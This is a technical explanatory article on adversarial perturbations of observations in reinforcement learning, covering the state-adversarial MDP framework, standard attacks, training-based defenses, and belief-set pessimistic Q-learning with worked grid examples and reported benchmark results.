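# Belief-State and Denoising Defenses Against Perturbed Observations in Reinforcement Learning

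## Perturbed observations and the defenses trained to withstand them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It chooses its actions based on observations, such as the pixels of a screen or the reading of a position sensor. In 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a well-trained agent fail by slightly altering these observations, without changing the world around the agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts such perturbations among the most extensively studied attacks on these systems. A faulty sensor can do similar harm without an attacker. For example, a car that steers by GPS can go off course when the signal is noisy.

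Defenses against perturbed observations fall into two broad groups. Training-based defenses change how the agent learns so that it still behaves well when the observation is wrong. Belief-state and denoising defenses treat the observation as uncertain evidence about the true state of the environment. They infer which states the agent might be in, clean the observation before the agent uses it, or test whether it has been altered.

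### A robot that reads its position from a sensor

As an example, a robot moves on a grid of square cells, one of which holds a charging dock and a few of which hold pits. The state is the robot's cell, and the actions are a step up, down, left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of +1, falling into a pit earns −1, and either ends the run. The robot's policy, π, maps a position reading to an action or to probabilities over actions.

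The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9, the dock is one cell to the right, and the robot heads for the dock whenever it can. Stepping right is worth 1. Stepping left is worth 0.81, because the robot then needs two more steps to reach the dock, which delays the reward until the third step. Stepping into a pit is worth −1. A robot with an accurate Q only has to pick the action with the highest value.

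When there are too many states for a table, as with images, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q with a neural network. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, researchers usually train a network that outputs the action directly, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

A reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single policy is best from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. This guarantee no longer holds when an attacker perturbs the agent's observations.

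### An attacker between the sensor and the policy

Zhang, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set B(s) for each true state s, which lists the observations that the attacker may show when the environment is in s. In most experiments B(s) contains everything within a distance ε of s. This ε is the attack budget, and it usually means that no single pixel or sensor reading may change by more than ε. Each time step then runs as follows:

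1. The environment is in the true state s. The attacker sees s and picks a perturbed observation ŝ from B(s).
2. The agent sees only ŝ and picks an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The reward R(s, a) and the next state s′ follow from the true state s and the action a. The perturbed observation has no direct effect on either.

Suppose the robot is just left of a pit. From one cell further left, it would normally step right and then turn to go around the pit. The attacker shifts the robot's position reading one cell to the left, so the robot steps right, as it should from the reported cell, and falls in.

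Finding the worst such sequence of lies is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. To the attacker, a fixed policy is one more piece of machinery in the environment. The attacker's states are the true states, its actions are the observations it may show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. These ingredients make an MDP, so an optimal attack exists, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. The agent's value under that attack satisfies

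V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The minimum covers future states as well as the current one, so an optimal attacker may forgo a small harm now for a larger one later.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved this problem on a grid much like the robot's floor. Their agent used an exact table instead of a neural network and easily reached its target when there was no attacker. An attacker who could shift the reading by one neighboring cell repeatedly drove it into a trap. The brittleness of neural networks therefore explains only part of the problem, because a policy that is optimal when readings are accurate can still pass too close to traps to be safe when they are perturbed.

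Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that when an attacker can perturb an agent's observations, there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. Their example has three states and two actions, stay and move on. Only moving on earns the reward in the first state, only staying earns it in the other two, and the attacker can make one state look like another. An agent that always stays has worst-case returns of 0, 100 and 100 from the three states, while one that chooses each action with equal probability gets 50 from each. No memoryless policy can match the better of these two returns from every state. To get 100 from the second state, the agent must stay on every observation that the attacker might show there. The attacker can then show one of those observations in the first state, where staying earns nothing.

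The 2020 paper left open whether an agent with memory always has a policy that is best from every starting state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, September 2026) used the same example to prove that it may not, even if its policy can use the whole history of observations and actions. The paper also proved that an equilibrium exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. This equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither the agent nor the attacker can improve on alone, and the agent's strategy in that pair is its best worst-case policy. The optimal robust policy is therefore defined only for given starting probabilities, which may be enough for a robot that always begins a shift in roughly the same place.

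Memory can help or hurt the agent, because the attacker can use it too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues built to show this, the agent's value is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both remember. Memory helped the agent in a short stretch of the Atari game Freeway, where it had to decide without knowing which of two similar screens it had started from. Its value there was about 0.82 when both sides had memory and 0.76 when neither did, compared with 0.86 when there was no attacker. These are exact or nearly exact solutions of small problems. On random test games, solving time grew roughly 20 to 30 times for every two extra steps of play, so nobody can yet compute such an equilibrium for a full game, and the practical defenses are all approximations.

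### The standard attacks

Most attacks choose each perturbation separately. Projected gradient descent (PGD), adopted from image classification, changes the observation in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases some measure of error. After every step, it projects the result back inside the ε limit. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), the measure for agents with a policy network is commonly the difference between the policy's outputs on the true and perturbed observations. The MaxDiff attack maximizes a difference of this kind. MinBest, which goes back to Huang's 2017 work, minimizes the probability that the agent takes the action it would otherwise prefer.

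*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks of this type myopic because they worsen the agent's current action without considering where the substitute action leads. A stronger attacker steers the agent toward a trap over several steps. The learned optimal attacker of Zhang and colleagues (2021) plans ahead in this way. It is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the attacker's MDP, with the agent's policy held fixed, and it needs no access to the policy's internals. Its drawback is that it must output a whole perturbed observation, which for a video game means an image.

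Sun and colleagues' PA-AD splits the attack into two steps. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor" then computes the perturbation within ε that pushes it furthest that way. The director only has to choose among actions, not images, but the attacker needs full access to the policy network.

Sun and colleagues compared these attacks on undefended agents. The table lists average returns for a DQN agent in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, and for a PPO agent controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

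| Attack | Pong, ε = 0.0002 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 21 | 5,261 |
| MaxDiff | 15 | 1,759 |
| MinBest | −10 | not applicable |
| Learned optimal attacker | 20 | −872 |
| PA-AD | −21 | −2,580 |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so the Pong budget is about a twentieth of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Random noise of that size has no effect, but PA-AD makes the agent lose every point. The learned attacker is optimal in theory, but it barely lowers the Pong score because its training did not converge on images. In Ant, it makes the robot walk backwards, and in HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, it does somewhat more damage than PA-AD. A good score against MinBest or MaxDiff is therefore weak evidence that a defense works, and so is a good score against a learned attacker whose training failed.

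### Training the policy to hold up

The first defenses mixed perturbed observations into the training data. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the resulting gains in robustness as limited. Later methods start from a clearer diagnosis, suggested by the grid example, that an agent can fail either because small changes in input cause large changes in its network's output or because its plan leaves no room for error.

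SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper that defined the SA-MDP, trains the network itself to resist perturbations. For each training state, it identifies the best action, then searches the observations within ε for the one where another action's estimated value most exceeds that of the best action. A penalty in the training loss lowers the other action's value relative to the best action's, and falls to zero once the best action's value is higher by a set margin for every observation within ε. For continuous actions, the same paper's SA-PPO penalizes the largest change in the policy's output that any allowed perturbation can cause.

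Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, took a related route with RADIAL. Their method passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a guaranteed lower and upper bound on Q for every action. If the lower bound of the best action lies above the upper bound of every other, no perturbation within ε can change the choice. RADIAL minimizes a weighted sum

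L = κ L_standard + (1 − κ) L_adversarial,

in which the adversarial part, for a DQN agent, penalizes overlap between the ranges. It weights each overlap by how much worse the rival action is. If the robot has two equally short routes to the dock, confusing them costs nothing and the penalty vanishes. Confusing the dock with a pit costs a great deal.

Neither penalty asks where the robot's route runs. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the gap with two ways home that are equally good in the absence of an attack, one of which passes beside a bomb. A policy can be smooth and still take the dangerous one, where a very small deviation is fatal. Their method, WocaR, trains a second value function for the worst case,

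Q_worst(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of [min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)],

where A_adv(s′) is the set of actions into which a perturbation within ε could mislead the policy at the next state s′. Bounds on the network's output, like those in RADIAL, supply a slightly enlarged version of that set, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. The policy then learns to score well on ordinary value and on worst-case value together. WocaR also retains a smoothness penalty, which it weights toward the states where a wrong decision costs most. It never has to train an attacker.

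Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from Zhang and colleagues (2021), trains an attacker and an agent in turns, freezing each while the other improves. Training both takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory of past observations and actions, and found that agents with this memory tended to withstand attacks better. With ordinary training, however, an LSTM agent was no more robust, so memory seems to help only if the agent learns what to use it for.

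All of these methods assume a particular kind of perturbation, usually one within ε, and may not protect against others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found ordinary policies more robust than those trained with RADIAL or a variant of SA-DQN under some changes in brightness, contrast or rotation. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, make two deeper criticisms. First, SA-DQN and WocaR choose actions from true states during training but from perturbed states afterwards, so the network is not trained on the task it later performs. Second, most training-based defenses make no systematic use of the agent's past observations and actions or its knowledge of how the environment behaves.

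### Why a lying sensor differs from a noisy one

An established model for agents that cannot see the true state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a fixed rule gives the probability of each observation in each true state. For example, the robot's sensor might be off by one cell to the left a tenth of the time, whatever the robot does. The agent can keep a probability for each cell it might occupy and update these probabilities with every reading, because it can use the rule to calculate how likely that reading was in each cell.

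An attacker chooses its perturbations in view of the agent's policy, so the observation probabilities change when the policy does, and the agent does not know them when it is deployed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that holding the attacker fixed turns the problem into a POMDP. They did this in their grid environment and used a standard POMDP solver to compute a new policy. With only eight internal memory states, this policy earned almost the full reward against the attacker that had sharply reduced the earlier policy's reward. The experiment shows how much past observations can help an agent, but it does not establish general robustness, since an attacker that learned of the new policy could change its rule. Exact solvers are also practical only in environments far smaller than those of deep reinforcement learning.

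Against an attacker, the robot cannot determine how probable each cell is, but it can determine which cells are possible. If the reading is cell 7 and the attacker can shift it by at most one, the robot is in cell 6, 7 or 8. If it was in cell 4 or 5 a moment ago and has just stepped right, it must be in cell 6. The set of true states that remain possible is called a belief set, and Sun and Zheng's agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case value over that set. This requires an estimate of ε and some model of how the environment changes. When the set stays large, the agent may reject good actions because they would do badly in states it is not in.

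Purification instead cleans the observation to produce a single corrected reading. Pixel noise on a game screen mostly produces images that the game could never draw, so a generative model trained on real screens can pull the image back toward one of them. Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, and their method does not require knowing ε. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a new attack, acknowledges that such defenses can weaken attacks within ε even when ε is large. The risk is that a correction may be plausible but wrong, giving the policy a clean image of a different state with no sign of the error.

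Flagging an observation is a simpler task, because the detector only has to decide whether something has altered it. A detector can leave the policy unchanged, and when it raises an alarm, it can hand over to a human operator or a reconstruction step. But an alarm doesn't give the robot its location, and frequent false alarms make the robot useless even when its readings are correct. Some false readings also look normal. If the sensor reports "cell 6" when the robot is in cell 7, the detector can find the error only by comparing the reading with where the robot was a moment ago or with another sensor.

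## Tracking the possible true states and choosing for the worst one

Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning (BP-DQN) tracks a belief set of possible true states and chooses an action for the worst one. On a small problem, a person can update the set and choose the action by hand. Larger problems require a neural network to approximate the set, and the approximation lacks some of the exact version's guarantees.

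### The states that remain possible

Write B_ε(o) for all the states within ε of an observation o. If the attacker never shifts a reading by more than ε, the true state must lie in B_ε(o), so the first reading gives the first belief set, M(0) = B_ε(o₀). Every later step has two parts:

1. Prediction. The agent takes action a and collects every state it could now be in: M′(t) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in M(t)}.
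2. Correction. It receives the next observation and keeps only the states that fit it: M(t+1) = M′(t) ∩ B_ε(oₜ₊₁).

Suppose the robot is in a corridor of numbered cells, ε is 2, and every move takes it exactly one cell. It reads 5, so it is somewhere in [3, 7]. It steps right, which moves the whole set to [4, 8]. The next reading is 8. On its own, that reading allows the five cells in [6, 10], but the robot cannot be past cell 8, so only the three cells in [6, 8] remain.

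The set does not shrink if the attacker always adds the same shift. If the shift is always 2, a robot in cell 5 reads 7 and has the set [5, 9]. After a step right, the set is [6, 10] and the reading is 8, which also allows [6, 10], so no cell is ruled out, however far the robot walks. In general, when every move has a certain result, the width of the set is 2ε minus the difference between the largest and smallest shifts so far. Random noise soon covers most of its range, which shrinks the set around the true position, but a constant shift leaves the width at 2ε. Only the map can then rule out cells. If the corridor ended at cell 10, a robot in cell 8 that read 10 would have the set [8, 10] instead of [8, 12].

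When moves can fail, the prediction step adds states instead of only shifting them. If a step right sometimes leaves the robot where it was, [3, 7] becomes [3, 8].

The method also depends on a correct ε. If the attacker can shift readings by 3 cells but the agent assumes 2, a robot in cell 5 may read 8 and start with the set [6, 10], which does not contain its true cell. If the shift stays constant, the set stays wrong and the agent has no sign of the error. The agent can detect the error only when the set becomes empty, which happens when two shifts differ by more than 4.

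POMDP researchers call this set the belief support. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines it as the set of states with nonzero probability, and points out that an agent can update it knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, without their exact probabilities. An attacker that stays within ε can change how likely each reading is, but not which readings are possible, so the update remains valid against it.

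### Choosing for the worst state

Given the set M, the agent picks

a = argmax over actions a of [min over s in M of Q(s, a)].

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a path around an obstacle. An agent that trusts a false reading of the obstacle's position plans the shortest path past that position and hits the real obstacle. A cautious agent draws a circle that covers every position the obstacle might have and plans a path that just touches the circle. This path is longer than necessary, but it avoids the obstacle wherever it is in the circle.

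In the corridor, suppose that cell 9 holds a pit and the robot can advance or wait. These values are invented for the example:

| Action | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the belief set [6, 8], the worst value of advancing is −1 and the worst value of waiting is 0.2, so the robot waits. If the next reading is 5, which allows [3, 7], the set shrinks to [6, 7]. Ruling out cell 8 raises the worst value of advancing to 0.8, so the robot advances. Without the belief set, the robot would have to guard against every cell within ε of its latest reading and would wait far more often.

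If the set contains the true state and Q is accurate, the action is worth at least its worst-case value. Sun and Zheng mention that an agent could instead maximize the average or the best value over the set, which gives up some safety for efficiency. In the table, advancing averages about 0.23 across the three cells, so an agent that maximized the average would advance, and would fall into the pit if it was in cell 8. The average also treats the cells as equally likely, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make the dangerous cell the true one.

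The rule can have a lower worst-case value than a randomized policy because it takes the minimum separately for each action and always picks a single action. Suppose the dock is next to the robot, but the robot can't tell on which side. Going left is worth 1 if the dock is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and going right is the reverse. Both actions have a worst-case value of 0, so the rule ranks them equally and guarantees only 0 whichever it picks. Tossing a coin would guarantee an expected value of 0.5, since the attacker has to choose the robot's reading before the coin lands. The three-state example in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper has the same structure, and the randomized policy had the better worst case there too.

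### Learning the values under the same rule

An ordinary DQN agent trains its network toward the target

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and Q′ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady. BP-DQN changes the target to

y = r + γ max over a′ of [min over m in M of Q′(m, a′)],

so the agent learns values on the assumption that it will keep choosing pessimistically. (The published pseudocode stores each move with the belief set from before it, although the target concerns the state after it. This may be a slip of notation.)

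Training starts from a DQN already trained on the task without attacks. At every step, a ten-step PGD search looks for the perturbed observation that most reduces the value of the agent's chosen action. The agent forms its belief set from that observation and acts, and the training environment supplies the true next state and the reward. The agent therefore trains on perturbed observations with the same decision rule it will use after training, which removes the mismatch that Sun and Zheng criticize in SA-DQN and WocaR. The network receives true states during training and the candidates in M afterwards, rather than raw observations.

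The new target also affects a robot that cannot shrink its set. If a constant shift keeps the set at [6, 8], waiting only leads to more waiting. With γ = 0.9, the target for waiting is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, then 0.162, and so on, so the network's value for waiting approaches 0. This is still better than −1, and the robot stands in the corridor forever. The rule has no term for the value of finding out more, so the robot will not, for example, walk to the end wall to learn where it is unless that trip scores well for other reasons.

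BP-DQN, the deep version, is more pessimistic than the table-based algorithm in the same paper. In the table-based update, the agent chooses its next action for the worst state but records the value of that action in the true next state. BP-DQN records the value in the worst state instead, so its estimates carry forward extra pessimism at every step. The theory below does not cover this change.

### How much pessimism can cost

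Sun and Zheng prove a bound for the table-based method, in a form that updates all states and actions at once. Each round derives the agent's maximin policy from the current table Qₙ, finds the attacker's best response, and updates every entry for that pair of policies. The agent guards against the whole of B_ε(o) and keeps no belief. Let Q* be the best achievable value when nobody attacks, and let Q^πₙ be the value of the round-n policy under its attack. Then, as n grows, the largest gap between the two is eventually at most

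(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · Δ, with Δ = 2εγ (l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)).

Here |S| is the number of states and R_max the largest reward. The constants l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities may change from one state to a nearby one. The proof has four steps:

1. If rewards and transitions change slowly between nearby states, so do the values. Their rate of change is at most L = l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ).
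2. The true state and the worst state the agent imagines both lie within ε of the reading, so they are at most 2ε apart. Choosing for the wrong one costs at most 2εL, and after discounting, one update is off by at most Δ = 2εγL.
3. Each round shrinks the old error by a factor γ and adds at most Δ. In the long run, the table is therefore within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q*.
4. A policy derived from a slightly wrong table errs at every step it takes. Adding up those errors introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ) and gives the final expression.

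The bound holds, but it is usually too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1, l_r = 1 and l_p = 0, Δ is 0.0198 and the bound is about 394. No return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy the bound. The budget ε would have to be below about 0.0025 for the bound to exclude anything. With γ = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is about 3.4 out of a possible 10, so it is somewhat informative for short tasks.

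These numbers also assume the most favorable case, l_p = 0, in which the next state does not depend on the current one. On the robot's floor, a step right from cell 5 always leads to cell 6, while the same step from cell 6 never does, so l_p is 1. With 100 cells and a budget of one cell, the bound is then about 394 million. In a continuous space, |S| is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound.

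Most of this looseness comes from errors in the learned table, which build up during learning and again when the agent acts on it. In the favorable example, an agent that had the correct Q* and applied the maximin rule would lose at most 0.02 per decision, or about 2 in total.

Measuring against Q* also inflates the gap. Q* is what an agent earns with nobody attacking, so the bound includes harm that no policy could avoid. It would be fairer to compare with the best return achievable under attack, which exists once the starting state, or its probabilities, are known. Sun and Zheng credit that result to He and colleagues, but the proof is in a related paper by largely the same group, *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022). Han and colleagues weight each starting state's worst-case value by its probability and prove that,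 with finitely many states and actions, some memoryless policy maximizes the sum. Their setting allows several agents to act together, and a single agent is the simplest case. Kaplowitz and colleagues' 2026 theorem on fixed starting probabilities is the counterpart for agents with memory. He and colleagues instead prove that an equilibrium holds from every state under additional assumptions, including a one-to-one match between the attacker's actions and the false states it can show. Han and colleagues show that such an equilibrium does not always exist.

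In their appendix, Sun and Zheng propose a definition of approximate optimality for cases where the probability of each starting state is known: a policy is approximately optimal if its return under attack is close to the best possible for each starting state. They leave open how to find such a policy.

### Why the iteration may never settle

Ordinary Q-learning theory relies on the update being a contraction: each update shrinks the maximum difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting table. The pessimistic update is a contraction only while the policy stays fixed, but in the algorithm the policy changes with the table.

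Sun and Zheng give a small counterexample with three states and three actions. Every action leads to the second state, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. The largest difference between the two tables below is 10, for action 2 in the second state.

| Action | First table: states 1, 2, 3 | Second table: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 11, 3 | 4, 2, −2 |
| 2 | 12, 10, 2 | 4, 0, −1 |
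| 3 | 12, 8, 1 | 4, 1, −3 |

The third state is the worst in both tables, so it determines the action. With the first table the agent takes action 1, whose worst value is 3. With the second it takes action 2, whose worst value is −1. But every move leads to the second state, so the update uses the values of these actions there, which are 11 in one table and 0 in the other. After the update, the tables differ by 11γ, which is more than the original difference of 10 when γ is above 10/11.

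This happens because one state determines the action and another determines its value. A small change at the first state can switch the action and make the value at the second jump. The example proves only that the usual guarantee of convergence no longer holds, not that the iteration diverges. The bound therefore applies to the worst of the policies the algorithm passes through in the long run, rather than to a final policy. In practice, anyone training such an agent has to decide when to stop and which version to keep.

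For someone who plans to use a particular agent, a lower bound on that agent's return is more useful than a formula covering all environments. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) pursues such bounds.

### Thirty guesses in place of the exact set

With continuous positions or many dimensions, intersecting the sets exactly becomes impractical. Sun and Zheng replace them with a particle-filter recurrent network, which Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2019), in *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed for prediction from sequences. A particle filter represents uncertainty as a cloud of guesses, each with a weight. A standard recurrent network carries a single memory vector from step to step. This one carries several, which share the same learned parameters, and treats each vector as one guess. At every step it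 does the following:

1. Move the guesses. A learned function updates each vector using the latest input, here the reading and the action, and adds random noise whose size the network has also learned. The noise keeps the guesses from all becoming the same.
2. Weigh them. A second learned function scores how well each guess fits the reading. The network multiplies the old weight by this score and rescales the weights to sum to 1.
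3. Resample. After a while nearly all the weight would sit on a few guesses, so the network draws a new set, mostly from the heavier ones. Ordinary drawing would block the gradients that training needs. Ma and colleagues therefore draw guess i with probability 0.5wᵢ + 0.5/K, where wᵢ is its weight and K the number of guesses, and they correct the new weights to compensate.
4. Predict. An output function turns the memory vectors into a position.

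Ma and colleagues train the network on two losses. The first measures the error in the prediction made from the weighted average of all the vectors, and the second falls as the individual vectors make the correct answer more likely. They tested the network on a robot that had to locate itself from noisy distances to landmarks in a highly symmetric maze, where several places look alike and a single guess can easily be wrong. With 30 vectors, the network predicted the robot's position better than a standard recurrent network of similar size.

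BP-DQN also uses 30 guesses, but keeps them separate instead of averaging them. The output function maps each guess to a predicted position, and these 30 positions form the belief set M. The agent evaluates Q at each position and applies the maximin rule. It no longer uses the weights, so an unlikely guess can rule out an action as easily as a likely one. During training, the agent also discards predictions more than ε from the current reading. With only 30 points, this can eliminate all of them, even when the true position is within ε.

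The network learns before the reinforcement learning starts, from 30 runs in which the agent moves at random and a random attacker perturbs its readings. Each run lasts at most 100 steps, giving at most 3,000 readings in total. Ma and colleagues used 10,000 runs for their maze, but their robot had a harder task because it received only distances, not a direct reading of its position.

The exact belief set always contains the true state if ε is right. Thirty predicted positions may not include it, in which case the worst value over them is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The scoring function also learns which errors are typical of a random attacker, and an attacker that chooses its errors differently may not fit that pattern. The same objection rules out ordinary POMDP methods, and the exact set avoids it by ignoring probabilities. Errors that scatter around zero tend to cancel over several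 readings, but a constant shift does not. Sun and Zheng list an attacker that exploits or manipulates the belief as an open problem.

### What happened in the Gridworld

The test environment is a 10 by 10 map with walls, a piece of gold and a bomb. The state is a pair of continuous coordinates, and the agent starts at a random place. It can move in eight directions, half a unit at a time. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 200 for reaching the gold and loses 50 for reaching the bomb. The run ends after at most 100 steps, so an agent that never finds either object scores −100. Sun and Zheng used attack budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, the larger of which equals one full step. Most altered coordinates are still places where the agent could really be, so it usually can't detect the attack from a single reading.

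The table shows average returns over ten runs.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.5 | MinBest, ε = 0.5 | PA-AD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 157 | 128 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 46 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR | −63 | −100 | −63 | −63 | −63 |
| RADIAL | −100 | −96 | −96 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

BP-DQN did well under every attack, and its lead over plain DQN under PGD at ε = 0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences mean little with ten runs. BP-DQN's apparent improvement under attack, for example, is not real, since its starting positions varied and the result without attack comes from a policy trained for the smaller budget. The mean of 114 under MinBest has a standard deviation of 114, which is consistent with about two of the ten runs failing completely and the rest going well. PA-AD is normally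 the stronger attack but did no visible damage here. Perhaps it failed to find a good attack against an agent with a belief, or the MinBest runs were unlucky.

The three training-based defenses provide a weak comparison because all of them scored worse than plain DQN even without an attack. They never learned the task properly, so their scores under attack are a poor measure of how well they resist perturbations. WocaR's agents wandered around or walked into the bomb. Sun and Zheng suspect two causes, the mismatch between training and later use, and loose estimates of how far a perturbation can move the network's output. Their setup may also have contributed, since they trained these agents for a million frames with the default settings from the original papers, which tested on other environments. BP-DQN trained for the same number of frames but started from a network that could already find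 the gold. SA-DQN or WocaR might have done much better with settings tuned for this map and the same starting network.

Plain DQN is therefore the useful comparison, and it leaves open which part of BP-DQN is responsible for the gain. Sun and Zheng tested the two parts separately under PGD at ε = 0.5:

| Version | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism only | −71 | 91 |
| Belief only | 46 | 134 |
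| Both | 176 | 16 |

With pessimism only, the agent guards against random points from everywhere within ε of the reading, and it does no better than plain DQN with its −53. Its mean and spread would match nine runs that timed out and one that reached the gold, so it seems to behave like the robot that stands in the corridor because it can never rule out the pit. With belief only, a plain DQN agent acts on a single predicted position, and some of its runs succeed while others fail badly. The combination does much better than either part, which fits the corridor example, where pessimism helped only once the set had become small.

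The test is a little unfair to the separate parts, however, because neither agent was trained under the conditions it faced in the test. The pessimism-only agent used a network trained with narrower belief sets, and the belief-only agent used one trained on true positions. An agent trained from the start to be pessimistic over the whole of B_ε(o) might score better than −71, though it would still have to handle the larger set.

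The experiment included no agent with a recurrent policy, so we can't tell whether an explicit belief set works better than a network that remembers its past readings. Sun and Zheng also did not test BP-DQN on game images. They judged that predicting the state from the past would take too much computation with 84 by 84 pixels per screen, so they use a diffusion model to generate the candidate states instead.

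### Training when the readings are already false

BP-DQN normally trains in a clean environment, where the true state is available after every step. SA-DQN and WocaR make the same assumption. A simulator can easily provide the true state, but a robot learning on a real factory floor with an already faulty sensor has no access to it.

Sun and Zheng tried a version for this case in an appendix. They kept 30 clean runs to train the belief network, then trained the policy in a Gridworld where PGD perturbed every reading with a budget of 0.1. The agent could no longer learn from the true position, so it stored the average of its 30 predicted positions instead.

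| Test condition | Clean training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 163 | 102 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 165 | 102 |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 176 | 56 |
| MinBest, ε = 0.1 | 147 | 79 |
| MinBest, ε = 0.5 | 114 | 31 |
| PA-AD, ε = 0.1 | 172 | 79 |
| PA-AD, ε = 0.5 | 177 | 13 |

The paper describes the loss as small and the remaining robustness as high. That is mostly fair for the diffusion version, tested in the game Freeway, but hard to accept for the Gridworld. There the agent lost more than a third of its return with no attack, and more than nine tenths under PA-AD at the larger budget. The standard deviations in the right-hand column run from 109 to 140, so many of these runs must have failed outright. The larger budget was also five times the training budget, so those rows also test generalization.

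Averaging the guesses probably causes part of the damage. If half of them place the agent on one side of a wall and half on the other, the average may lie inside the wall, and the network then learns a value for a position the agent can never occupy. Errors in the belief network now also affect the Q-network during training, whereas clean training would have corrected them with the true state. Even this version needs a period when someone can confirm that the sensor's readings are correct, though a short one is enough.

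### Memory without an explicit belief

An agent can also use its past observations without listing the possible states, as in the LSTM version of ATLA from Zhang and colleagues. The attacker trains alongside the agent, so the training data contain the false observations that currently mislead the agent most effectively. The method needs no estimate of the environment's dynamics and, unlike BP-DQN, handles continuous actions.

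For each simulated robot, the table below shows the lowest average return under any of six types of attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
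| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Training against an attacker made more difference than memory did in all four environments. In Walker2d, for example, ATLA without memory roughly doubled the worst return, and adding an LSTM raised it by about another 1,000 points. The smoothness penalty, similar to the one in SA-PPO, made the largest difference in Ant, whose readings contain 111 numbers. The agent's main problem there seems to be that its network reacts too sharply to small changes in the readings, which memory does little to correct.

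The LSTM results may also somewhat overstate the agent's robustness. The proof behind the learned attacker assumes an agent without memory. Against an agent that remembers, the worst attack may depend on what the agent has seen so far, and an attacker that looks only at the current state can miss it. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' small games, memory on both sides sometimes left the agent worse off, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

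He and colleagues use a simpler form of memory, giving the policy the last few readings together. Their equilibrium result still holds for such policies under the same assumptions, and in their experiments these policies did better than those given only the latest reading. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) proposes a "virtual" form of alternating training.

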